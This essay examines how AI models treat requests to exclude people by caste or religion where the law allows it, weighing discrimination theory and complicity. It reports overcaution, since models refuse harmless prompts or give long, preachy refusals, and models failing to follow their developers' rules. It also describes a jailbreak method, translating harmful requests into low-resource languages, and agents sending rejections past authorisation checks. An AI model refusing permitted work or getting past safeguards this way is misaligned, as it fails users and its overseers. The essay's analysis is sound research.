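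When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna to reconsider its answers on affirmative action, usually telling it to avoid bias, its score fell from 77% to an average of 25%. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier to apply. To test this, they had each model decide whether group membership mattered before answering the question.

The new prompt raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score on affirmative action to 90%, but its accuracy across the whole set, including the questions where equal treatment was right, fell from 60% to 52%. The prompt made the model distinguish between groups more often but did little to improve its judgment of when to do so. In the first step, the model decided that group membership mattered in 97% of cases, when the correct figure was half.

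These scores have two limits. The models had to reply with a single letter and no explanation, but people who want help with a marriage profile don't ask for answers in that form. The answers scored as correct on the value-based questions are also open to dispute. In the affirmative action set, for example, the correct answer is to support extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into jobs where they are underrepresented, but many people would call equal treatment the right answer.

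Still, the results suggest a problem for operators. If a property portal tells its model to "avoid bias", the model might remove "Hindu families only" from listings, but it could also remove lawful preferences that have a stronger justification, such as a religious charity's housing for its own members.

### Refusing too much, or unevenly

Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues (2024) built a test called *XSTest* from 250 safe prompts, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2 refused more than a third of them, while GPT-4 refused far fewer. Some prompts mention discrimination in a harmless or absurd way, but they don't ask for help choosing a tenant or a spouse.

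Refusals can also depend on who is asking and in what language. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's refusal rate changed with the user's stated age, gender and ethnicity. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests in English but answered most of them in at least one of several less common languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

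Both studies used old models and requests much more dangerous than a rental listing. But they show that a difference in how models behave between countries isn't necessarily a response to local law or custom. If a landlord who writes in Marathi gets more help than one who writes in English, the model may have had less safety training in Marathi.

### Do models follow their developers' rules?

OpenAI's roommate examples imply that its model should leave "Hindu families only" out of the Mumbai listing, but a model might not follow its developer's rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules. GPT-4.1 wrote a total of 2,360 test prompts covering each rule. Three of the tested models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged whether each answer complied, including their own.

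Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 74%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed a set of Google rules 64%. GPT-4.1 followed the rules less often than the older GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One of OpenAI's rules was that refusals should be short and free of preaching, and its own models mostly followed it. Claude and Gemini models often failed because their refusals were long or sounded judgmental. A landlord in Mumbai would notice the difference, though Anthropic and Google hadn't promised to follow OpenAI's rule.

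The figures from Ahmed and colleagues can't establish that a current model would break the rule on discriminatory advertisements a quarter of the time, which would often let the landlord get the listing he wanted just by asking again. They chose prompts that ranged from easy to difficult, so the averages don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, and compliance varied widely between rules. The judges also differed in strictness, with Gemini more lenient than GPT-4.1. Developers have since replaced the models and some of the rules.

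### An experiment that would answer the question

None of the studies described here gave models an ordinary request for help with a lawful exclusion and counted how often the models helped, removed the exclusion or declined. Researchers could test this fairly simply by sending the same few requests many times and changing one detail at a time.

| What changes | Versions | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
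| Country | India, United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan, none given | Whether location affects the answer |
| Trait | Religion, caste, ethnicity, diet, having children | Whether models treat caste like religion, and whether they notice proxies |
| Domain | Marriage, housing, work | Whether models allow more choice in private life |
| Direction | Larger group excludes smaller, or the reverse | Whether a Parsi trust gets a different answer from a Hindu landlord |
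| Wording | "Only" one group, or "no" members of another | Whether politeness changes the result |

These combinations make 360 requests. With 15 phrasings of each, a researcher would need 5,400 replies per model, about a fifth of what Naik and colleagues collected. Varying the phrasing is better than repeating one prompt, since a model may react to a particular word.

The researchers would sort each reply into one of five categories: full help, partial help, removing the exclusion without saying so, asking a question first, or declining. They should also record any moral criticism, which can accompany any of the five.

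A simple comparison of Mumbai with Brooklyn wouldn't show that a model was responding to housing law, because it might be more or less cautious about India in general. Marriage can serve as a control, since a same-caste shortlist is lawful in both places. If h is the share of requests that get full help, the effect specific to housing is

(h for housing in Mumbai − h for housing in Brooklyn) − (h for marriage in Mumbai − h for marriage in Brooklyn)

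Suppose a model fully helped with 40% of the housing listings from Mumbai and 10% of those from Brooklyn, and with 80% of the marriage requests from Mumbai and 70% of those from Brooklyn. The gap is 30 points for housing and 10 for marriage, so a general difference between the countries can't explain 20 points of the housing gap.

Even those 20 points could reflect either law or custom, because the two usually change together at a border. Comparisons within a country would help to separate them. In Britain, a landlord who shares a kitchen with the tenant can legally ask for a Hindu lodger, but one who lives elsewhere cannot, although the neighbours might feel much the same about both. In India, the law on choosing a spouse is the same in the centre and the South, but opposition to inter-caste marriage is far stronger in the centre. If a model helped a family in Bhopal more readily than a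 family in Chennai, it would be following custom, or at least a stereotype about it.

Other versions could test how a model handles uncertain information. The user might name the country, mention only a rent in rupees, or give no clue except the language. In half of the prompts, the landlord could add "this is legal here", which is probably true in Mumbai and false in Brooklyn. A careful model would give the claim more weight in Mumbai. The researchers could also move the exclusion from the user's message to the operator's instructions, where a matrimonial site might put it.

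A model could sort most of the replies into categories, but people would need to check a sample, given how much the judges in *SpecEval* differed. Some of those people should come from the groups that the requests exclude, because a Muslim tenant and a Hindu landlord may disagree about whether a reply was a polite explanation or a lecture.

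## Is it wrong to choose by caste or religion where the law allows it?

A lawful act can still be wrong, so the Mumbai landlord's legal freedom to turn away Muslims doesn't settle whether he should. A legislature may even have good reason to keep some wrongs legal. Dorfman (2019) argues in *The Limited Case for Discrimination's Legality* that treating people as free agents means leaving them some room to give up discriminatory motives by themselves. If that is right, a legislature can permit an act without approving of it.

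### What makes discrimination wrong

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives extra weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off, and he counts the small contributions that many separate acts make to a group's disadvantage. A Dalit applicant whom the shop owner rejects loses wages, and he belongs to a group that has lost many jobs in the same way.

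One difficulty is that a single shop owner contributes so little to caste inequality that nobody would notice if he stopped discriminating. Another is that some discrimination seems wrong even when it harms nobody. Suppose an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women, but convincingly blames her performance. She soon finds a better-paid job, nobody learns his motive, and women in general are no worse off. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the employer has a bad character but did nothing impermissible. Others reply that a general rule against discrimination prevents more harm than letting people judge their own cases, so the employer was wrong to break it.

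Benjamin Eidelson, an American legal philosopher, would say that the employer disrespected her. On his view, respecting people as equals means giving their interests the same weight as anyone else's unless there is a good reason not to, and her sex wasn't one. He also thinks we owe it to people to treat them as individuals, by paying attention to what they have made of their own lives instead of inferring everything from their group. Someone can fail to do either without hating anyone. A landlord who has nothing against Muslims, but never considers how losing the flat would affect them, still fails to give their interests equal weight.

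Critics object that motives affect how much we should blame someone, not whether the act was permissible. A man who saves a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward has still done the right thing. T. M. Scanlon defends this view in general but makes an exception for discrimination, because an employer's reason does seem able to make an otherwise acceptable dismissal wrong.

Deborah Hellman, an American law professor, argues that an act is wrong if it demeans people, meaning that it expresses their inferiority and comes from someone with power over them. In her view, what an act expresses depends on local history. Godman (2024) repeats her example of a Confederate flag outside a government building. The flag is an insult to Black Americans because of slavery and segregation, but it might not have that meaning in another country.

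Local circumstances therefore matter more on Hellman's account than on the others, but majority opinion doesn't determine what counts as an insult. A separate cup for Dalits would still express the idea that Dalits pollute, even if most people in the village saw nothing demeaning in it. The usual objection is that a demeaning message is wrong only because of something else, such as the harm it causes. If a tourist innocently uses a word that is a slur in the local language, it is hard to say what was wrong with it unless someone is hurt, and then the harm seems to explain the wrong.

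Sophia Moreau, a Canadian philosopher, thinks there are several wrongs, all of them ways of failing to treat people as equals:

- **Subordination.** The act helps to keep a group at a lower standing, with less power and less of other people's consideration.
- **Lost deliberative freedom.** People have to treat a trait such as their religion as a cost whenever they decide where to live, where to work or whom to spend time with.
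- **Denial of a basic good.** People lose access to something they need in order to be, and to be seen as, full members of society.

Critics doubt that these three wrongs are separate. Losing a flat, for example, may count as a denial of equality only because it adds to a group's subordination. The overlap matters little for the landlord, whose listing seems to wrong Muslims in all three ways, but it matters for marriage, where subordination may be the only wrong that applies.

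| | Same-caste shortlist | "Vegetarian Hindu families only" | Job advertisement for one community |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Often little to the man rejected, but it helps to maintain caste | A lost flat, for people with fewer flats open to them | Lost wages, which cost most where other jobs are scarce |
| **Disrespect** (Eidelson) | Depends on the family's reasons | Wrong if he discounts tenants' interests because of their faith | Wrong, since he rejects applicants without considering them |
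| **Demeaning message** (Hellman) | Likely if it shuts out Dalits, less clear between castes of similar rank | Likely, given how often landlords turn Muslims away | Likely if the excluded group has long been kept out of good jobs |
| **Unequal treatment** (Moreau) | May subordinate, but nobody has a claim to this particular spouse | Makes religion a cost and limits access to housing | Makes community a cost and limits access to work |

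The four accounts largely agree that the shop owner acts wrongly. He has power over applicants, they need the work, and belonging to his community has little to do with serving customers. If he showed that the people he excludes are prosperous and have plenty of other offers, the case against him would be weaker on three of the accounts, but not on Eidelson's, because a rich applicant's interests also deserve consideration.

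The housing case is nearly as clear. The landlord may have a real interest in keeping meat out of the kitchen, especially if he shares it, but asking for a vegetarian tenant already protects that interest. Requiring the tenant to be Hindu as well excludes only vegetarians of other faiths, so he needs a separate reason for it, and the most likely reasons are about the people themselves.

A landlord might appeal to his freedom of association or religion. *Discrimination-Free Zones and Free-to-Discriminate Zones*, an essay on how far American discrimination law should reach, accepts that the law should leave parts of life unregulated to protect those freedoms. But it argues that the law should cover most commercial settings, since people can exercise the same freedoms elsewhere. The argument also applies to the ethics of choosing tenants by caste or religion. A landlord who lives across the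 city can worship and choose his friends as he likes, whoever rents his flat.

### Is marriage a special case?

The Pune family can make a much better appeal to freedom of association. A marriage shapes almost every day of a person's life, and few people would want anyone else to have a say in it. The family can also argue that food, festivals, language and raising children go more smoothly when husband and wife grew up with the same habits, and that relatives who approve of the match will help. They can point out, too, that the Dalit engineer has no right to marry their daughter, so they take nothing from him by looking elsewhere.

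That last argument shows only that the engineer can't demand the marriage. A job applicant has no right to the shop owner's job either, yet he can fairly complain if the owner rules out his whole community, because he is objecting to how the owner chose. To show that the family did nothing wrong, the argument also needs the premise that people may choose a spouse for any reason at all, which most people don't believe. If the family said that Dalits were dirty, even many defenders of arranged marriage would think they had treated the engineer badly.

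In *Do we have a duty not to discriminate when we date?*, Degn and Midtgaard consider this argument from freedom of association and three others, based on self-interest, the limited power of a private person, and the idea that love and duty are incompatible. They conclude that none of the four rules out a weak moral duty not to discriminate, and that such a duty often supports the freedoms it is supposed to threaten. For example, a person who drops a blanket rule against some group has more people to choose from.

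A weak duty wouldn't oblige anyone to marry. It might require the Pune family to read the engineer's profile before saying no, and to have a reason that concerns him. Anyone who finds even this too intrusive has to explain why an obligation that nobody enforces, and that people can meet with a few minutes' thought, would damage the freedom to choose a spouse.

Arranged marriage also complicates the appeal to freedom, because the person getting married may not be the one setting the conditions. If the daughter wants a husband of her own caste, the restriction is her own choice. If she doesn't care, or already loves someone else, her parents are using an argument for free choice to narrow hers. Similarly, the argument that nobody can control desire may excuse a woman who isn't attracted to a particular man, but her parents are deliberately applying a criterion to a list of strangers.

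### Ambedkar on endogamy

B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who later led the drafting of India's Constitution, gave the most influential argument against treating same-caste marriage as a private taste. In *Castes in India* (1917), he reviewed several definitions of caste and rejected most of their elements as side effects. He traced ideas of pollution to the priests, and the refusal to eat with outsiders to caste being a closed group. He concluded that endogamy, or marriage within the group, was the only characteristic peculiar to caste.

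Ambedkar then asked how a group could stop its members from marrying outsiders. It would need roughly equal numbers of marriageable men and women, or some would look for partners elsewhere. A husband's or wife's death upsets this balance, because the survivor might marry out or take a partner meant for someone else. Ambedkar argued that several cruel Indian customs existed to solve this problem and keep marriage inside the group. In his account, burning widows or forbidding them to remarry dealt with the surplus women, and marrying widowers to girls below the usual age dealt with the surplus men.

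Ambedkar suggested that caste spread after the Brahmins closed themselves off and other groups copied them because of their prestige. Still others had no choice: "Some closed the door: others found it closed against them." He rejected the idea that Brahmins had imposed the system on everyone else. His account helps explain why Dalits and Adivasis in Pew's survey supported marriage within the caste about as firmly as Brahmins did. If every other group refuses to marry outsiders, marrying within your own caste may be the only realistic option, and people can come to value it for that reason.

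Ambedkar's account of how caste began is speculative, but the moral argument doesn't depend on it. If families married across caste lines freely for several generations, most people would have ancestors from many castes, and hereditary castes couldn't survive because it would be hard to say who belonged to which. In *Annihilation of Caste*, a speech he wrote in 1936 for a Hindu reform group that then cancelled the event, he concluded that intermarriage was the real remedy and that shared dinners between castes would never be enough.

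This argument applies even if the Pune family despises no one. Banerjee and colleagues found that many families in Bengal aren't trying to marry into a higher caste. That could count in their favour on Eidelson's account, but it makes no difference on Ambedkar's, because a group that closes itself off excludes others even when it does so politely.

The argument that the family acts wrongly needs three premises: caste is unjust, endogamy helps maintain it, and individuals have a duty not to help maintain an injustice even when their own part is tiny. Few philosophers would dispute the first, and Ambedkar makes a strong case for the second. The third is the weakest, because India has hundreds of millions of married people and one more inter-caste wedding in Pune would change nothing measurable. Defenders of the family can add that fixing unjust social patterns is mainly a job for governments.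 Their opponents can reply that the same reasoning would excuse every voter and every polluter, whose individual effects are also tiny, and that no government can end endogamy while leaving people free to marry whom they like.

Ambedkar was reluctant to blame ordinary families. He wrote that Hindus observed caste because they were deeply religious, and that reformers should attack the authority of the scriptures that taught it. He compared organising inter-caste marriages to "forced feeding". So someone can accept his whole argument about the effects of endogamy and still think the Pune family deserve more sympathy than criticism.

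### Race, attraction and compatibility

American writers have made a related argument about race. In *Sexual Racism* (2015), Bedi argues that people need the chance of a loving relationship for almost any good life, much as they need the chance of a job, so justice applies to how a society distributes that chance. He considers it unjust to rank possible partners by race in a way that reinforces racial hierarchy or stereotypes. His later book, *Private Racism*, extends the argument to other racial injustice outside government.

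Bedi's main evidence comes from OkCupid, an American dating site. The site used people's answers to questions to score how compatible they were, and the scores were about equally high across racial groups, but reply rates differed by race. White men got more replies than men of any other group, and Black women and Asian men were among the least likely to hear back. Bedi concludes that users were not treating race as a proxy for shared values or interests, which leaves little to justify the preference.

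This argument applies only partly to caste. A same-caste shortlist can reinforce a hierarchy, but families usually defend it as a matter of compatibility, and Bedi's point about racist ideas of beauty hardly applies when parents choose from a list. The Bengali study can't show whether that defence is sincere, because a letter doesn't reveal how a household cooks or prays. A fairer test would be whether the family would accept a Dalit who shared all their habits. If not, compatibility isn't their reason. Many families never find out whether they would, because they filter by caste before reading anything else.

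Bedi doesn't want the state to tell people whom to love, because he thinks our choice of partner is too central to who we are, and desire too unpredictable, for coercion to be acceptable. He would instead stop dating sites from offering searches by race. Steuwer (2024), in *Private discrimination, marriage markets, and caste*, similarly proposes banning caste filters on commercial matchmaking services while legally protecting families' own choices. Both proposals shift the question from the person choosing to whoever helps them choose.

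In *Intimate Discrimination*, Emens (2009) is more cautious about judging individuals. She thinks choosing a partner by race, sex or disability can be good, bad or neutral, depending on the context. She is more concerned with how the state shapes who meets whom. On race, she thinks the state should aim to lift burdens such as residential segregation, not to promote mixed couples. Her argument connects the Pune family to the Mumbai landlord. If landlords keep Hindus and Muslims in separate districts, Hindu and Muslim children are less likely to meet, and a family that never considers a Muslim son-in-law may never have known a Muslim neighbour.

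### Does religion differ from caste?

The Pune family's request would be easier to defend if they wanted a Hindu husband of any caste. A religion is partly a set of things people do together, such as praying, fasting and teaching children what to believe. A couple who disagree about whether to baptise their son have a real problem, and a devout person can reasonably want to avoid it. Bedi adds that someone rejected for his religion can sometimes become acceptable by converting, whereas nobody can convert to another race. Nobody can convert to a higher caste either. A Dalit who adopts every custom of a Brahmin household is still a Dalit to families who care about caste.

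The difference between caste and religion is less clear in practice. Many families who say they want a husband of their own faith mean the faith he was born into, and might turn down a sincere convert while accepting a born Hindu who never prays. For them, religion works more like caste. Conversion is also a lot to ask. The fact that a Muslim could in theory become a Hindu doesn't make it fair to refuse him a flat until he does.

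A devout family might say that caste is part of their religion, so respect for faith should cover it. Ambedkar agreed that orthodox Hinduism made caste sacred. He considered this the main difference from caste among Muslims, Sikhs and Christians, who practised it but had no religious duty to do so. He thought the sacredness of caste counted against the religion and did not justify the custom. Mahatma Gandhi, replying to the speech in 1936, denied that caste had anything to do with religion. The family can give up caste without giving up their faith if Gandhi was right, but they face a real conflict if Ambedkar was. Either way, a sincere religious motive doesn't change how the practice affects the people it ranks lowest.

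The case for treating religion more leniently than caste assumes that the couple would share a religious life. It is strongest for marriage between believers, weaker for families who only want a spouse with the right religious label, and very weak for landlords and employers, because a tenant's prayers don't affect an owner who lives elsewhere and a shop assistant can sell rice without sharing the owner's beliefs.

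### Excluding others in order to survive

Members of a tiny religious diaspora who look only for spouses of their own faith seem to be in a different position from a dominant group that wants to keep its privileges, and on three of the four accounts they are. A prosperous Hindu whom the Parsi trust turns away can rent almost anywhere else, so the harm is small. Parsis have no history of treating Hindus as inferior, so the refusal is unlikely to demean him, and it doesn't lower the standing of Hindus. Eidelson's account is the exception, because the Hindu applicant's interests count as much as anyone's. But the trust can say that it gave those interests due weight and had a good reason to put Parsis first.

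Bedi leaves room for a similar exception. He suggests that a Black person who wants only Black partners may be resisting racist ideas of beauty, in which case the preference might not be unjust. Ambedkar's theory supports the minority in another way, since he used the Parsis as an example of a community that became closed because others shut it out. A small group isn't wholly to blame for marrying within itself if the larger groups around it won't marry its members.

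However, a minority's excuse for favouring its own members depends on whether the group is vulnerable and whom it keeps out, not just on its size. Brahmins and Jains are both minorities in India. Jains are prosperous on average, and in Pew's survey they were the most likely to reject a Dalit neighbour. A Jain housing society in Mumbai that excluded Dalits couldn't defend itself by citing the size of its community. A Muslim shop owner who hires Muslims because other employers won't has a better case than a Brahmin who hires Brahmins, but his case is weaker if the applicant he rejects is a Dalit with just as few options.

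People who appeal to survival also assume that the group's continued existence is valuable enough to justify turning people away. When the philosopher S. Radhakrishnan pointed to Hinduism's four thousand years of history, Ambedkar replied that it mattered how a community lived, not simply whether it did. But he was criticising a large and powerful religion, and the loss of a small one might be more serious, since its language, rituals and memories could disappear with it. Even people who want a community to last can disagree about how to keep it alive. India's census counted about 57,000 Parsis in 2011, roughly half as many as in the 1940s. Some Parsis would accept converts and the children of women who marry outside the community, while others think that a community that did so would no longer be Parsi.

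Keeping a community alive also burdens its own members, as it burdened widows in Ambedkar's account. In a faith with only a few hundred young adults, a woman who must marry within it may have a handful of possible husbands and like none of them. People in her community can fairly tell her how much they hope she will marry within the faith. But if the housing trust would evict her for marrying someone else, it is punishing her for her choice of husband as well as choosing its tenants.

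## Does a model that helps share the responsibility?

If the Mumbai landlord does wrong by turning away Muslims, the model that writes his listing may share responsibility. Nobody blames the painter who redecorates the flat or the bank that handles the rent, though both help him let it. Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits with one's help, and it is hard to say which kinds of help count.

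### What complicity requires

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that helps cause it, or at least could have. People who commit a wrong together are full partners in it, which is more than being complicit. Pardoning a wrong long afterwards falls short of complicity because the pardon did not help cause it.

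*Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) describes conditions for complicity. The helper must act voluntarily and must believe, or have good reason to believe, that the other person is doing wrong and that the help will contribute to it. Sharing the wrongdoer's aim isn't necessary, but it makes the complicity worse.

To judge how wrong the help is, Lepora and Goodin multiply two things:

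wrongness of helping = badness of the wrong × size of the contribution

If the Pune family does nothing wrong by choosing within their caste, the first term is zero and no amount of help makes a model complicit. If a wrong is serious but the help is trivial, the product is small. The contribution shrinks as more people contribute. It also shrinks when there are more later points at which chance or somebody's decision could still prevent the wrong, which matters a great deal for AI agents.

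A complicit helper may still have acted rightly overall. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply the account to fertility doctors whose clinics promote unproven treatments. They think complicit doctors have to answer for their complicity, which might mean challenging the practice, playing a smaller part in it, or explaining openly why they take part.

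Katz doubts that the multiplication captures everything. Suppose Carla buys a dress that she knows enslaved children made, from a retailer with a million other customers. Her contribution is minute, yet buying the dress still seems to show some disregard for the children. Katz considers this closer to an offence than to a clear wrong, and thinks Carla should avoid it if the burden of doing so is reasonable. A Muslim in Mumbai might likewise feel disregarded by a company whose model readily writes "Hindu families only". But Carla would bear the burden of her choice herself, whereas most of the burden of a model's refusal falls on the landlord rather than the developer.

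### The model or the company?

A model can be complicit only if it can bear responsibility. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes the view of sceptics who argue that AI systems only predict text from patterns in their training data, and neither understand nor endorse the ethical statements they produce. If the sceptics are right, a model fails the conditions about knowledge and voluntary action; otherwise, it may share the blame. The developer bears some responsibility in either case, because it decided how the model would behave.

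The developer could object that none of its employees ever reads the landlord's message. In one of Katz's examples, the only knife shop in town sells a knife to a man whose talk makes it clear that he is about to go on a stabbing spree. The seller is strongly complicit. The developer might say it is more like the knife's manufacturer, which knows that a few of its knives will be used in crimes but not which ones.

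However, the factory never hears from the customer, whereas the landlord states his purpose in the request. The developer has also decided in advance, through training and written rules, how its model responds to such requests. That makes the developer more like a shop owner who tells his staff what to do when a customer says he plans to stab someone. If the owner tells them to sell the knife anyway, his absence that day doesn't let him plead ignorance. OpenAI seems to accept part of this. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision counts attention to the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions as part of minimising harm.

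A developer may not know how its model treats Muslim or Dalit surnames, but Lepora and Goodin also hold people responsible for culpable ignorance. After several published audits of caste bias, a company that never tested for it would have a weak excuse.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that it can become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. The landlord's share needn't shrink because others have one too. In an experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people punished selfish behaviour about equally whether it followed advice from a human or an AI. They held human advisers more responsible than AI advisers when the person took the advice, though this result was exploratory. So people might blame a letting agent more than a chatbot for the same suggestion,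 but their judgments don't establish who is actually responsible.

### A ladder of involvement

The landlord could ask a model for anything from an explanation to a finished decision.

| What the model does | What it contributes | What the landlord still has to do before someone loses the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the custom | Background information | Everything |
| Drafts the listing | Wording | Publish it, answer enquiries and choose |
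| Filters by a stated trait | Fast sorting | Accept the list and choose |
| Infers the trait | A guess about each applicant's religion | Accept the list and choose |
| Ranks applicants | A judgment about who is suitable | Decide how far down the list to read |
| Sends rejections as an agent | The decision and its delivery | Nothing |

If the landlord asks the model to explain why many housing societies in Mumbai prefer vegetarians, he isn't asking it to help exclude anyone. A Muslim tenant or a journalist could ask the same question and get the same answer. The model would contribute more to discrimination if it told him how to turn Muslims away without their noticing.

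When a model drafts a rental listing that says "Hindu families only", the landlord still has to post it. A Muslim couple might call anyway, and he might relent after meeting them. These chances for him to change his mind make the model's contribution to the harm smaller. But the listing does some harm by itself, because most Muslims who read it won't call.

**Filtering.** Now suppose he has 200 application forms that ask for the applicant's religion. He could sort them by religion himself in an hour, so the model mainly saves him time. But the model is now sorting particular people, whereas in drafting it described a flat to strangers.

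If the forms don't ask about religion, the model has to guess it from names, and the exclusion may depend on that guess. How much this adds to the model's responsibility depends on what the landlord could do alone. He would recognise many Muslim names, but he might not know which castes the surnames of applicants from distant states belong to. A model that tells him is doing something like tracing Buraku ancestry, which Osaka forbids detectives to do. It also overrides the choice of an applicant who deliberately left religion or caste off the form.

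Inference is also easier for a safety rule to miss, as the surname test in *DECASTE* suggested.

Suppose a landlord asks a model to rank applicants by who would "fit in best" with the neighbours, without mentioning religion. The model has to decide what fitting in means. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, distinguishes people who make a plan from people who adopt someone else's, whether eagerly or merely by complying. A model that drafts "Hindu families only" on request is following the landlord's plan. But if it decides by itself that Muslims won't fit in, it has made part of the plan, and the landlord may never have wanted that part. More of the responsibility then belongs to the developer.

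OpenAI already sells agents that could screen and reject tenants for a landlord. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots" as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that pursue a user's goals across whatever apps the user connects. A landlord could connect his email and ask the agent to find a suitable Hindu family. The agent might then reject a couple he would have liked in person, before he knew they existed.

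At this point the help is hardly secondary. If the agent is capable of responsibility, it looks like a full partner in the rejection. If it isn't, the landlord rejected the couple himself, using a very capable tool that the developer supplied. Either way, the developer contributed more than it did with the draft, because nobody has a later chance to change course.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec calls for extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email. Dots also go through a separate check before they act. But a check limited to whether the landlord had authorised the rejection would let it through, because he had. Such a check protects users from their agents but does little to protect the people who receive the agents' messages.

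Human review is similarly weak when the reviewer wants the exclusion. It can still catch errors, such as a Hindu applicant whose surname the model took for a Muslim one, and give the landlord a chance to reconsider, but only if he looks at the people he is rejecting. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems, argues that designers should make sure overseers have the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires. A landlord who reads only the top ten of 200 ranked applications has neither for the other 190, which he rejects on the model's ranking alone.

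### Working through "vegetarians only"

The same two-word proxy can be an honest requirement, a disguise for discrimination or a bad guess. Suppose 100 people apply for the Mumbai flat.

| | Applicants | Vegetarians | Rejected if the rule is "vegetarians only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Muslim | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Other faiths | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The rule burdens Muslims much more heavily, rejecting 90% of them and 57% of Hindus. Yet most of the people it rejects are Hindus. A landlord who only wanted to keep Muslims out would turn away 40 tenants he was happy to have, and might still rent to one of the two vegetarian Muslims.

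His motive is therefore likely to show in the exceptions he makes. If he waives the rule for a Hindu family who eat chicken, or finds another reason to reject vegetarian Muslims, diet was a pretext. There is no such evidence when a model drafts the listing, because nobody has applied yet. But a model that handles the applications might come across some, and would then have reason to believe that it is helping to exclude people by religion.

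Things get worse if the forms don't ask about diet and the landlord tells the model to pick out the likely vegetarians. The model has little to go on except names, so it uses religion as a proxy for diet. In the crudest version, it selects everyone with a Hindu name and nobody else. That rejects all six vegetarians of other faiths and keeps 40 people who eat meat. Only 43% of the selected applicants would be vegetarian, compared with 36% of the original 100. The model would have sorted people directly by religion and barely helped a landlord who really cared about diet.

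Guessing applicants' diets from region and caste as well as religion might be more accurate, but it would add caste discrimination to the religious kind. The landlord could instead ask applicants what they eat. He could also replace "vegetarians only" with "no cooking meat in the flat", which would keep meat out of his kitchen and still let him accept a Muslim couple who are willing to eat it elsewhere. If he rejects that wording because "those people" would still be living there, he has shown that his motive is to exclude Muslims.

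### "He would do it anyway"

The landlord can type "Hindu families only" himself faster than he can ask a model to do it, and families can already search matrimonial websites by caste. If the exclusion will happen regardless, a refusal seems to do nothing but annoy the user.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner considers the same defence from an arms dealer, who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. Gardner replies that the dealer is responsible for his own deals in a way that he isn't responsible for his rivals'. He can justify his deals by pointing to the rival deals they prevented only if preventing them was his reason for dealing, which it usually isn't.

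A developer could occasionally meet this test. If it had evidence that the Pune family would otherwise use a website that pushes people towards even narrower filters, and it helped them for that reason, the alternative would be a real part of its justification. If it helped because it didn't want to lose customers to a rival chatbot, it would be in the arms dealer's position.

Katz uses a vote to show that unnecessary help can still contribute. If a motion needs three votes and gets four, each voter can truthfully say it would have passed without them, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them helped pass it. Lepora and Goodin similarly count help as a contribution if it could easily have been essential, even if it turned out not to be.

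The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further. As Katz explains his view, people who knowingly do their part towards a shared goal are responsible for the result even if they made no difference to it. Katz rejects this for shoppers, since Carla wants a dress and doesn't share the retailer's goals. Kutz's view applies better to a model than to Carla, because a model that drafts the landlord's listing takes on his goal as its task, if it makes sense to say that a model has goals at all.

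The case against helping is weaker when the user could easily get the same result without the model, because the model then contributes less. This argument is strongest for a three-word restriction in a listing and much weaker for sorting thousands of surnames by caste, which few users could do by themselves. Even with the listing, some landlords might hesitate if they had to type the words themselves. Gardner thinks the risk that help will make the difference in cases like these helps to justify a general rule against assisting wrongdoers, though nobody knows how many landlords would hesitate.

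### Respectability and the word processor

A landlord who would be embarrassed to write "no Muslims" may be comfortable with a listing that describes the flat as "ideally suited to a traditional Hindu household". On this argument, a model that writes the polished version makes exclusion look respectable and so encourages more of it.

But polite phrases for excluding people are much older than AI, and a reader of the listing usually can't tell that a model wrote it. Politeness may spare Muslim readers an insult, though they can't rent the flat either way. A researcher could test whether better prose leads more landlords to exclude people by giving them either a blunt draft or a polished one and counting how many keep the restriction.

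The argument is more convincing for scores and rankings. Naik and colleagues cite research showing that users often see AI assessments as objective and authoritative even when they reflect social norms. A landlord who sees "suitability: 4 out of 10" beside a Muslim name can tell himself he is following the evidence, a reassurance he wouldn't get from his own prejudice.

Defenders of full help can reply that a model is a general-purpose tool like Microsoft Word, which nobody blames for a discriminatory listing written in it. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives them some support, since it calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and compares AI to basic internet infrastructure.

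Unlike a word processor, which gives the same help whatever the text means, a model composes the sentences, and developers already train it to treat some requests differently because of their meaning. A developer whose model can recognise an exclusionary request has to choose how it responds, and full help is one of the choices. OpenAI also wants its models to exercise good judgment, so it would be odd for it to disclaim responsibility on the ground that they have no judgment.

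Still, the ability to monitor people doesn't always create a duty to do it. A telephone company could now use software to listen for landlords who discriminate, and most people would be appalled if it did. Someone can accept that a model understands the listing and still think good judgment means behaving like a word processor, at least for text the user would publish under his own name. The comparison fails when the model takes a larger part in the decision, because a word processor doesn't guess anyone's religion or send rejections.

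### How scale changes the harm

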